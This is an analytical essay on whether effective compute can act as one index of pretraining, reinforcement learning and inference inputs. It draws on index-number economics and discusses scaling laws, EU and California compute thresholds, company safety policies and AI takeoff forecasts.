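RL is the better use of compute when a model gets one attempt, but pretraining is better when it gets sixteen. No index of pretraining and RL compute can rank the last two models correctly for both uses. In Leontief's terms, the number of attempts is an input outside the group that changes the rate at which inputs inside the group substitute for each other. With one attempt, a FLOP of RL can replace a substantial amount of pretraining, but with sixteen it replaces almost none if RL leaves pass@16 flat, and its value is negative if RL lowers pass@16.

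How general this is depends on whether RL can give a model new abilities, which is unresolved. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which language models without RL matched or outperformed their RL-trained versions when both had many attempts. This suggests that RL mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. Another 2025 study, by Yuan and colleagues, found that RL can combine existing skills into new ones. If so, RL-trained models would also solve problems that the original model could not solve in any realistic number of attempts, and RL would remain useful at large k.

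Parameters and tokens did much better on this test. Before RL, the best split between them at each compute budget was nearly the same for the pretraining loss, pass@1 and pass@16. In these experiments, pretraining compute was therefore a suitable index whether the model had one attempt or sixteen, but an index combining pretraining and RL compute was not.

### When larger models get fewer attempts

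Attempts by a larger model cost more, so a fixed inference budget pays for fewer of them. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included this cost in a scaling law. They used 106 pretrained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and tested them on eight tasks. One of their two formulas adds a term for the number of attempts k to the Chinchilla law:

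L = E + A·N^-α + B·D^-β + H·k^-δ.

Here L is the average negative logarithm of pass@k, and H and δ are fitted constants. Each input has its own term, so parameters and tokens are weakly separable from the number of attempts.

The result changes if the user fixes inference compute instead. Each attempt takes about 2N operations per token, so a budget of I operations per token allows k = I/(2N) attempts. The last term becomes H·(2N/I)^δ, which rises with the number of parameters. The number of tokens that one extra parameter replaces is then

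(αA·N^-(α+1) − δH·(2/I)^δ·N^(δ−1)) / (βB·D^-(β+1)).

The subtracted part, which is the loss from having fewer attempts, contains I, so the exchange rate now depends on the inference budget and weak separability fails. Whether an index of parameters and tokens exists can therefore depend on how one measures the omitted input. This conclusion comes from applying Leontief's theorem to the formula, a step Roberts, Cho and colleagues do not take.

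The researchers calculated the best models for an inference budget of 140 billion operations per token, enough for one attempt by the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla or 70 attempts by a model with 1 billion parameters. The best models were far smaller than those sized by the Chinchilla rule and were trained on far more tokens per parameter. The researchers' other formula, which predicts the success rate directly, gave results even further from that rule. To check these results, they trained models on far more data than usual for their size. These models outperformed models with the usual ratio of tokens to parameters under the same inference budgets, and the advantage persisted after fine-tuning.

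Both formulas assume that parameters and tokens affect the results of repeated attempts only through a Chinchilla-type loss, so their agreement is not independent evidence for that assumption. The chess results support the assumption, but only for small models. The recommendations for large training runs, up to 10²⁵ FLOP, extrapolate from models with fewer than a billion parameters on fairly simple tasks.

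### What reasoning models are worth in pretraining compute

Reasoning models combine RL with a larger inference budget. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates their compute-equivalent gain at about 10-fold. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. o1-high's gain on GPQA Diamond was about 9-fold. The estimates ranged from roughly 1-fold to 100-fold across the model pairs and benchmarks.

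Epoch AI roughly divided this gain by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run with and without extended thinking, with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Assuming that the main difference in the two models' training was reasoning training, it attributed about half of the gain to that training and half to the longer thinking. Because the two effects multiply, each is a factor of about 3.

The same trained model therefore has about three times as much effective compute with extended thinking as without it. An effective-compute figure in this sense is incomplete unless it specifies the inference budget. Tools and other software raise the same difficulty. In another article, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 does substantially better with tools, although its training compute is unchanged.

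The longer answers take much more compute to generate. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens per answer as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer.

Whether reasoning is cheaper than a tenfold increase in pretraining depends on how much people use the model. Under the Chinchilla rule, ten times the pretraining compute means about 3.2 times the parameters, so each token costs 3.2 times as much to generate. The larger model costs much more to train than the reasoning model but less per answer. With Epoch AI's figures, the larger model becomes cheaper overall once users' answers, counted at their usual length without reasoning, total 0.5 to 1.6 times the original number of training tokens. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is 5 to 16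 trillion tokens of answers. This calculation leaves out the cost of RL and of reading users' questions, and it assumes that enough data exists for the larger pretraining run.

The estimate of 10 is rough. Successive GPT models had better recipes as well as more compute, so the fitted curve probably overstates the effect of compute and underestimates how much more of it GPT-4o would have needed. Epoch AI also points out that a very large gain may correspond to a pretraining run that would need more text than is available.

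The gain from reasoning also varies between tasks. For the version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the largest thinking budget, it was four times as high on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, and little on GeoBench or a test of creative writing. Epoch AI suggests that developers can more easily train models on tasks whose answers a program can check. Such tasks are also common among benchmarks, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates what reasoning adds to other kinds of work.

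## Building a usable index when the conditions fail

Lawmakers and AI companies often need one number even though the training inputs do not meet the conditions for an exact index. They can add up the FLOP from every training stage, or estimate how much compute a reference recipe would need. Economists also use a chained index, which adds up small changes with weights that shift as the inputs do.

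### Adding up FLOP

Laws usually use the plain sum. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. California's SB 53 (2025) sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also uses an unweighted sum to estimate training compute for its database.

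The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use compute because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. One threshold can therefore replace two. The guidelines also use a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

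Two of the guidelines' examples show a drawback of this simplicity. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. A model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above it. If both had the same recipe and equally good data, the larger model would have about 15 times the effective compute of the smaller under the effective-share formula for overtrained models. The factor of 15 is rough because the smaller model was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter, far outside the evidence for that formula, but it is much less doubtful that the larger model had more effective compute.

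The total also depends on what counts as training. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission generally includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten, the total includes the compute used to generate all 100. It excludes failed experiments, the training of the separate reward models that score attempts during RL, and the training of any larger "teacher" model that the new model learns to imitate (distillation). Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision. A developer's estimate may be off by up to 30%.

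The exclusions can matter far more than that margin. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate an earlier one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities but took only 3% as much compute to train. If DistilBERT's total excludes the compute used to train BERT, these nearly equal models appear about 33-fold apart. Counting rules also differ on synthetic text. Generating it for the model phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The EU's rules count such compute if the text is private, while Epoch AI's database leaves it out.

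### One weight for every stage

Even when everyone agrees on what to count, a sum gives a FLOP the same weight at every stage. Suppose the true index of pretraining compute P and RL compute R is geometric:

P^0.8 × R^0.2.

The weight of 0.2 is an assumption, in line with the lowest optimal RL share in the chess experiments. The table shows what happens when RL compute grows while pretraining compute stays fixed.

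| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | Increase in the sum | Increase in the geometric index |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 9% | 58% |
| From 10% to 100% | 82% | 58% |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 450% | 58% |

The sum undervalues RL when RL is a small share of total compute and overvalues it when the share is large. When RL takes 20% of the total, the sum and the index agree on small changes. That is also the best split for this index, so a plain sum is reasonable for developers who already divide their compute well. Developers did not do this in the early years of reasoning models. The 9% in the first row is smaller than the error the EU allows in an estimate.

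The weights can also determine which models a law covers. According to Epoch AI, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law. By the geometric index, a run with 20% of its compute in RL would need about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match a 10²⁵ FLOP run with 1% in RL, and would stay well below the law's threshold.

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for instance because algorithms have improved. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If recipes improve threefold a year, a threshold that marks a fixed level of capability has to fall by two thirds each year, while one that singles out the leading models has to rise as those models grow. California has chosen to track the leading models, and its law requires a state agency to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition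 so that it applies to models at the frontier. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to a change.

Epoch AI notes that periodic updates to the threshold could be enough if the only change were better pretraining algorithms. Updates cannot correct for compute that moves between stages, because that changes how the models rank, and a new threshold only moves the cutoff within the same ranking.

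The sum still has practical advantages. Developers roughly know their training compute before they start, auditors can check it afterward, and regulators can compare it between companies. Epoch AI suggests that a threshold only needs to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny, without predicting exactly what they can do. The EU law allows for a rough threshold, since the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact.

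### Effective compute in company safety policies

AI companies wanted a measure that accounts for better training recipes, and their earlier safety policies used effective compute. Larsen objects that the policies did not specify the task, which techniques belonged to the baseline, or the scale at which to make the comparison.

These gaps affect when a rule applies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* called for new safety tests when effective compute doubled. A modern transformer needs twice the FLOP to reach that doubling if the reference is also a modern transformer but, by the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, only 1.65 times the FLOP if the reference is an LSTM.

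Larsen also describes an extreme case in which LSTMs almost stop improving with scale. The switch to transformers could then count as a millionfold gain in effective compute even though the new models were only slightly better. On a reference curve with an exponent of 0.01, for example, a 13% reduction in reducible loss is equivalent to a millionfold increase in compute. An old reference recipe can thus make the index extremely sensitive to small changes in loss at scales where the recipe was never used, which is where forecasters and regulators most want to use the index.

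Larsen expects effective compute to become even harder to define for systems that reason better than today's language models but know fewer facts. An effective-compute figure for such a system would need a fixed relative weighting of reasoning and knowledge, and different users would choose different weightings.

Anthropic had trouble applying its own measure. Its first policy required a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin for further scaling between tests. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reports that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it relied on rough predictions.

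The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one of its thresholds at a doubling of the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities", if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Effective compute still appears in a footnote that explains the doubling. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring something like 81-fold growth (nine times nine). This assumes that the second ninefold increase adds as much capability as the first, which multiplying the factors does not test.

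OpenAI now separates capability measures from compute thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is organized around areas of dangerous capability, such as biology and chemistry. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, uses the compute thresholds in the law and notes that the *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on them.

### Benchmark scores as a replacement

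Larsen would replace effective compute with benchmark scores. A company might promise, for example, to run its thorough safety tests after every 5% gain on a simple benchmark such as MMLU. Such a benchmark costs little to run, and the rule still makes sense when developers change how they build models.

One objection to relying on a benchmark is that developers can game it more easily than a FLOP count. Larsen takes this seriously but replies that effective compute has the same weakness, because its value also depends on a benchmark. A developer could make a model do badly on the chosen test and then report that effective compute had not grown. That reply answers the defenders of effective compute, but a plain FLOP count is still harder to game if the rules count every large use of compute. When a commenter asked why policies should not just use actual FLOP, Larsen answered that after a large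 improvement in algorithms, two models with the same FLOP could differ greatly in capability.

Benchmark scores also don't rise evenly with capability. In the S-shaped formula that Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted to benchmark results, going from 90% to 95% takes 3.7 times as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 55%. A five-point trigger therefore becomes less sensitive as models approach a perfect score, and the company has to keep replacing the benchmark. No one can know a score before training either, whereas California asks its reviewers to favor definitions that developers can apply in advance. These weaknesses are a reason to use scores together with compute. A FLOP threshold can determine before training which models to test, and the scores can then determine what else the developer must do. Epoch AI likewise suggests combining compute with other evaluations.

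### A chained index

The geometric index used the same weights at every scale. If the true weights change, an analyst can keep re-estimating them and chain the results together. The French economist François Divisia proposed an index of this kind in the 1920s. For pretraining compute P and RL compute R, the index grows over each short interval by a weighted average:

growth of the index = s × growth of P + (1 − s) × growth of R.

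The weight s is the improvement from 1% more P, divided by the sum of the improvements from 1% more P and from 1% more R. The analyst needs to know only the current exchange rate, not the whole production function.

Real data come in steps, such as one observation a year. *Aggregation Problems in the Measurement of Capital* (Diewert, 1980) compares several index formulas for such data. The Törnqvist index averages the weights at the start and end of each step. If P doubles, R quadruples and both weights are one half at each end, the index grows by a factor of 2^0.5 × 4^0.5, or 2.83. This formula is exact if the true index is a translog function homogeneous of degree one. Cai and colleagues used the translog for benchmark skills without requiring homogeneity. Diewert also finds that updating the weights every period brings the formulas' results closer together, because each step is small.

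Economists usually take the weights from spending, because an input's share of spending equals its share of the combined effect when a firm minimizes its costs. But if a FLOP costs the same in pretraining and RL, the spending shares are the shares of FLOP, and the chained index grows exactly as fast as the plain sum of FLOP. When RL compute was 1% of pretraining compute, it would have had a weight of about 1%, compared with 20% in the geometric index. A chained index improves on the sum only if the weights come from experiments that vary each input separately, and few developers publish such experiments.

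### When the route changes the answer

A chained index also has a flaw that better data cannot fix. Two developers with the same starting inputs and the same final inputs can get different index values because they increased the inputs in a different order.

Take the loss

E + 2·P^-0.5 + 4·R^-0.25,

with both inputs measured in multiples of their starting amounts. One percent more P reduces the loss in proportion to P^-0.5, and one percent more R reduces it in proportion to R^-0.25, so the weight on P is

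s = P^-0.5 / (P^-0.5 + R^-0.25).

Both inputs start at 1 and end at 100, and the index starts at 1.

| Order | Index after the first step | Index at the end |
|---|---|---|
| P first, then R | 3.3 | 161 |
| R first, then P | 5.3 | 53 |
| Both together, in proportion | – | 100 |

In all three cases the reducible loss falls from 6 to about 1.46, because the final runs are identical. The index values differ because each input's weight depends on how much of the other input the developer already has. If P rises first, P's part of the loss shrinks to a tenth, and R's weight then stays between 76% and 91% while R rises. If R rises first, its weight starts at 50% and falls to 24%.

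A developer could raise P, raise R, lower P, and then lower R. Every input would be back where it started, but the index would have tripled.

With equal exponents, every route gives 100. The reason is general, and for two inputs the proof is short. Let p and r be the logarithms of P and R, so that a small step changes the logarithm of the index by s·dp + (1 − s)·dr. These changes add up to the same total along every route exactly when

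∂s/∂r = ∂(1 − s)/∂p, which is the same as ∂s/∂p + ∂s/∂r = 0.

The sum on the left of the second equation is the rate at which s changes when both inputs grow by the same percentage. It is zero everywhere only if s depends on P/R alone. Since s/(1 − s) equals the exchange rate times P/R, the exchange rate must then also depend only on P/R, which is the definition of homotheticity.

*Divisia index numbers* (Hulten, 1973) is the standard reference on this condition. A later encyclopedia entry, *Divisia Index* (Hulten, 2018), describes a potential function as the link between the index and the underlying economic structure. Height is a familiar potential function, since the total climb between two points on a mountain is the same by every trail. A chained index likewise needs a potential function to give the same answer for every path between two points.

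No formula avoids the difficulty. Balk (2005), in *Divisia price and quantity indices*, observes that every index comparing two dates can be understood as a chained index along some curve, so choosing a formula amounts to choosing a curve. Usher (1974), in *The Suitability of the Divisia Index for the Measurement of Economic Aggregates*, concludes that the conditions for an accurate Divisia index are very restrictive and typically do not hold where economists use it. Hillinger, who calls homotheticity a "Santa Claus hypothesis", still prefers the Törnqvist formula, which did better than its rivals in a numerical example without homotheticity.

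How much the order matters depends on the gap between the exponents, which is large in the example. Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents for parameters and tokens are nearly equal. If both inputs start at the best split and rise a hundredfold, the chained index ends at 96 when parameters rise first and 104 when tokens do. An error of this size is harmless for most purposes. For pretraining and RL compute, no one has measured a frontier model's production function well enough to say how large the error would be. The order matters there because developers scaled up pretraining for years before they spent much on RL, while a new company could scale up both at once.

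### How close to separable is close enough

No index is exact, and Fisher (1969), in *Approximate Aggregation and the Leontief Conditions*, largely rules out even a nearly right one where the exchange rates depend strongly on something the index leaves out. An approximate index requires Leontief's conditions to hold approximately, unless the functions involved become more and more irregular as the approximation improves.

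To simplify the argument, suppose an index predicts performance to within an error e, whatever the level of the omitted input. Two runs with the same index value have the same prediction, so their results can differ by at most 2e. Curves of equal index must therefore be close to curves of equal performance at every level of the omitted input, and the exchange rates should hardly change with that level.

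The exception arises because two functions can have nearly the same values but very different slopes. Adding the ripple 0.001·sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by as much as 1. Fisher relates such irregularities to violations of Lipschitz conditions, which limit how abruptly a function can change. Published scaling laws are smooth curves without such ripples, so the exception is little help for building an index from them.

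The same reasoning gives a minimum error when two runs swap ranks between two settings. If a higher index value always means a better predicted result, the index ranks the runs in the same order in both settings, so it gets the order wrong in one of them. In that setting, its prediction for at least one run is off by at least half the gap between the runs' actual results.

In the chess experiments, the fitted law implies that one of two models with equal pretraining loss is 1.2 percentage points ahead after a little RL and 1.2 points behind after a lot. Any index of parameters and tokens must therefore be off by at least 0.6 points somewhere, which is tolerable. In the invented example with easy and hard puzzles, the model with more RL is 14 points ahead with one attempt and 32 points behind with sixteen. Any index of pretraining and RL compute that ignores the number of attempts must be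 off by at least 7 points. Developers can check for such reversals without fitting a scaling law, by looking for pairs of models whose ranking flips when the task or the inference budget changes.

### What to report with an index

An index that holds only under certain conditions is still useful to people who know the conditions. The table lists four of these conditions, using Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and modern transformers as an example.

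| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference recipe | An LSTM trained on 40 tokens per parameter, with tuned learning rates |
| Scale | The gain is 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 at 2.5 |
| Task set | Loss on web text, in passages of 128 tokens |
| Range | Fits to runs from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward, the largest of them about 2 × 10¹⁷ |

For a finished model, the task set should include the inference budget and any tools. The range should cover the proportions of the inputs as well as their total. For example, an exchange rate measured when RL compute was between 1% and 10% of pretraining compute is weak evidence about a run that splits its compute equally between the two, even if the total is the same.

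## What the index does inside forecasts of AI progress

To forecast AI progress, researchers have to turn predictions about chips, spending and research into a prediction about what AI can do. Several well-known models do this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. They use a curve to convert effective compute into the share of work that AI can automate. Researchers mainly use these models to study takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing nearly all of it.

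### From chips and software to automated tasks

Tom Davidson, who also led the survey of post-training gains, built one such model in a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Its basic equation is

effective compute = software × physical compute.

Davidson represents every kind of algorithmic progress this way. Davidson also assumes that developers will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can do all cognitive work, by improving and scaling up current approaches.

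Davidson's summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, estimates that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. Davidson interpolates to estimate the effective compute needed for shares in between. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, effective compute is also an input, with capital and labor, to the production of goods and to hardware and software research.

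A 10,000-fold increase therefore has the same effect whether it comes from chips, software or a mixture. As in Cunningham and colleagues' formula, only the product of software and compute matters. This means that in the model, software and compute are weakly separable from data, reinforcement learning and the choice of task, and their index is homothetic.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI affects the whole economy, has the same structure. The cost of one effective FLOP per year is 1/(H × S), where H is the FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware provides and S is the number of effective FLOP each physical FLOP is worth. Software improves at the yearly rate

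θ × S^-φ × I^λ,

where I is spending on software research and θ, φ and λ are constants. The size of training runs does not appear in this formula, so a larger run cannot make an existing algorithm more valuable per FLOP.

*GATE* adds the inference budget with a second formula,

C_T × ι^(1/m),

where C_T is the effective compute of the largest training run, ι is inference compute as a multiple of the normal amount, and m is between 1 and 2. With m = 2, using 100 times as much inference compute is equivalent to ten times as much training. Epoch AI limits ι because extra inference can replace only a few orders of magnitude of training. Up to that limit, the exchange rate is the same for every task, although the measured gains from reasoning differ widely between tasks. Epoch AI calls effective compute a "sufficient statistic" for AI capabilities, but acknowledges that it leaves out data and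 any change in algorithmic gains with scale.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a simpler model by Thomas Kwa. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate is

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E_half)).

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the benchmark formula, C is compute, S is software efficiency, and E_half is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks. The constant v determines how quickly the automated share of tasks responds to effective compute. METR's range for v implies that raising this share from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The share depends on C and S only through their product, so this model makes the same separability assumption as Davidson's.

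AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also multiplies training compute by software efficiency. It estimates how much effective compute an AI needs to replace a company's programmers by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete about half the time. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) adds two other ways to estimate this amount, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on the revenue of the leading AI company.

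The update also replaces effective compute on the model's front page with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many benchmarks, partly because the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". But the model calculates the score as a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm of effective compute. The same combinations of compute and software therefore still count as equal, so the separability assumption remains. The model also assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, guesses that modeling data separately would make the forecasts slightly later.

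The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* includes one forecast that doesn't use the index. One author's median estimates are that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months, and that AI can replace programmers when the speedup reaches 20. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This calculation avoids the problems of effective compute, but it cannot predict what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

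### Holding the chips fixed

That question is central to the debate over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes them better researchers, and progress accelerates without more chips. To estimate the pace, forecasters usually start from past software progress. Whether that works depends on how algorithmic gains vary with scale.

Suppose the gain of the current recipe over a fixed reference depends on both the recipe and the compute budget. Its percentage growth over a short period is then

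effect of new recipes at a fixed budget + e × growth of the budget,

where e is the percentage increase in the gain from 1% more compute. If gains are constant across scales, e is zero and past software growth carries over unchanged. If they rise with scale, the second term disappears when compute stops growing. In Gundlach and colleagues' series of transformers with one unchanging recipe, the second term accounts for all of the 63% yearly growth measured against LSTMs.

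Forethought uses that team's results to estimate how much this matters. From 2017 to 2025, the gain grew 21,400-fold along the historical path of rising compute, but only 155-fold at a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP. It doubled about every 7 months on the historical path and about every 13 months at the fixed budget, so about half of the historical doublings came from larger budgets.

These figures come from an earlier version of the paper. The revised *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives smaller totals over a different period. The yearly rates in the table follow from the totals.

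| Version | With historical growth in compute | With a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier, 2017–2025 | 21,400-fold (3.5-fold a year) | 155-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP (1.9-fold a year) |
| Revised, 2012–2023 | 3,360-fold (2.1-fold a year) | About 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP (1.3-fold a year) |

The 20-fold gain is smaller than the 32-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues expect from hardware over ten years under Moore's law. For developers with very small budgets, better chips may therefore have mattered more than better algorithms.

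A difference of this size would greatly change a takeoff forecast. At the middle of METR's range for 1/v, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 500,000 times as much effective compute. METR assumes that software efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, and at those rates the increase takes about five years. If compute stayed fixed and software kept improving fivefold a year, it would take about eight years. If compute stayed fixed and half of the software growth, measured in orders of magnitude, had come from larger budgets, it would take about sixteen. These calculations hold the growth rates constant, so they leave out the acceleration from automated research that METR's full model includes.

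However, both fixed budgets in the table are tiny, and the result depends on their size. In the earlier version of the paper, compute reaches about 10²³ FLOP by 2025. If developers had used 10²³ FLOP from the start, moving from the 2017 reference recipe to the 2025 recipe would still have been a 21,400-fold gain, because the gain depends only on the budget at which the recipes are compared. The slower rate therefore applies to a developer whose budget stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but may not apply to one whose budget stays at 10²⁶ FLOP.

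A forecast for that company depends mainly on how much new recipes would add to its current one. The revised paper's components suggest a modest historical rate. At the 2023 budget, the improvements after the switch to transformers multiply to about 10-fold, or 1.5-fold a year over six years. This leaves out better data and reinforcement learning, so the true rate was probably higher. It also leaves out the transformer itself, and another discovery of that size would change the forecast greatly.

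Developers also need time to retrain a model with improved software. The AI Futures team used to leave this time out of its forecasting model. The latest version simulates the training run, which makes the predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

### Why the finding could raise or lower a forecast

Progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, and the future may resemble the past, which supports a slower forecast. But Forethought argues that scale-dependent gains could also justify a faster one. If each level of compute makes a different set of algorithms worthwhile, the small gains available at past scales are weak evidence of what researchers will find at larger ones. A software intelligence explosion that began after training runs reached 10³² FLOP might use algorithms that would be useless at 10²⁷.

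Larger budgets can also make good algorithms easier to notice, because their lead over well-tuned alternatives grows. In Forethought's example, a badly implemented transformer would still clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale, even if the poor implementation cut its advantage from 1,000-fold to 100-fold.

Epoch AI sees two opposing corrections to existing models of a software intelligence explosion. These models depend heavily on r, the returns to software research. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, and an explosion requires r to be greater than 1. Many estimates of r assume that software efficiency grows threefold a year, but Epoch AI's best guess is now tenfold. If research effort grew as fast as those estimates assume, the higher figure roughly doubles r, because 10 is about 3². But if larger training runs caused half of the software growth,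 measured in orders of magnitude, research effort caused only the other half, and r returns to about its original value.

The near cancellation is partly a coincidence, because the tenfold rate includes post-training while the correction for scale comes from small pretraining experiments. Epoch AI concludes that an explosion is less likely than it seemed before this analysis, but still possible. Even if algorithms depend on scale, better data could cause an explosion, for instance if AI researchers could build much better RL tasks without larger training runs.

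The finding also affects regulation. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters also want to restrict algorithmic research, because they expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold a year. At that rate, five years of research would make a run at the limit 243 times as effective. At the fixed-budget rate of 1.9-fold a year, the increase would be about 23-fold, so the limit would hold back progress for longer. This estimate is rough because the 1.9-fold rate comes from a budget a million times smaller than the limit.

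Some plans would let compute grow while slowing algorithmic research. One of them, AI 2040, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Forethought concludes that it would be difficult to prevent the discovery of useful algorithms if they become more powerful and easier to notice as training runs grow.

### A new paradigm measured in old units

Davidson notes a further problem with measuring progress in effective compute, which is that the size of an improvement depends on the paradigm used to measure it. Suppose researchers discover a new paradigm in which each doubling of compute raises capability as much as a thousandfold increase does today. An improvement equivalent to a ten-billion-fold increase in compute under the old paradigm would then be equivalent to only about a tenfold increase under the new one.

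This is a more extreme version of the choice between an LSTM and a transformer as the reference recipe. It also affects the thresholds in takeoff models. Davidson's 10,000-fold gap between partial and full automation is measured in units of the current paradigm. Under the hypothetical new paradigm, a developer could cross it with 2.5 times as much compute. The forecast would have to change even though the tasks and the capability they require had stayed the same.

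### Folding reinforcement learning into one yearly rate

Most estimates of software progress come from pretraining, so forecasters have to add something for reinforcement learning. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates that overall algorithmic progress is about 4.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for pretraining loss alone, was threefold. Greenblatt has compute growing 3.5-fold a year, so effective compute grows about 16-fold. He calls the 4.5 figure a best guess, made by judging recent gains by eye, and warns that it depends heavily on which benchmarks one includes.

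Some of the difference between 3 and 4.5 may come from early growth in RL compute, which hardly changes total FLOP and so looks like better algorithms. A tenfold increase in RL compute raises the geometric index used earlier by 58%, so a tenfold increase every year could explain the whole 50% difference, although the index's weight of 0.2 on RL is only an assumption. Such increases cannot continue for long once RL uses a large share of the budget. Greenblatt estimated in May 2025 that companies had room for about 30 times as much RL compute as OpenAI's o3 used, and left open whether progress would slow once they had used it.

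Greenblatt also excludes some purchases from the algorithmic rate. A company that pays people to build thousands of RL tasks accumulates a stock of data, much as it accumulates chips. This stock does not multiply training compute the way a better algorithm does. A program that generates good tasks is more like an algorithm, so the right category depends on how companies make the tasks, which they rarely disclose.

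In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware progress* (2025), Lifland estimates software progress at 6.3-fold a year. The evidence suggested about fourfold, but Lifland raised the figure to account for algorithms whose gains grow with compute. That adjustment makes sense only while compute keeps growing, and Lifland expects compute growth to slow from 4.5-fold a year to 1.55-fold by 2031. If the adjustment shrinks in proportion to compute growth, with both measured in orders of magnitude, the software rate would fall to about 4.6-fold a year, even if researchers kept finding new algorithms at the same pace.

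Estimates from 2026 are no closer together. METR assumes fivefold growth a year, while Epoch AI estimates tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Over five years, fivefold growth compounds to a factor of about 3,000 and tenfold growth to 100,000. In a later update, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expects faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, after previously expecting slightly slower progress. The forecast is for effective compute "or something like ECI", the Epoch index. One reason for the change is that AI systems now do more with better scaffolding, the software that organizes their work on large tasks. Developers can improve scaffolding without retraining the model, so part of what this forecast counts as growth in effective compute may involve no training.
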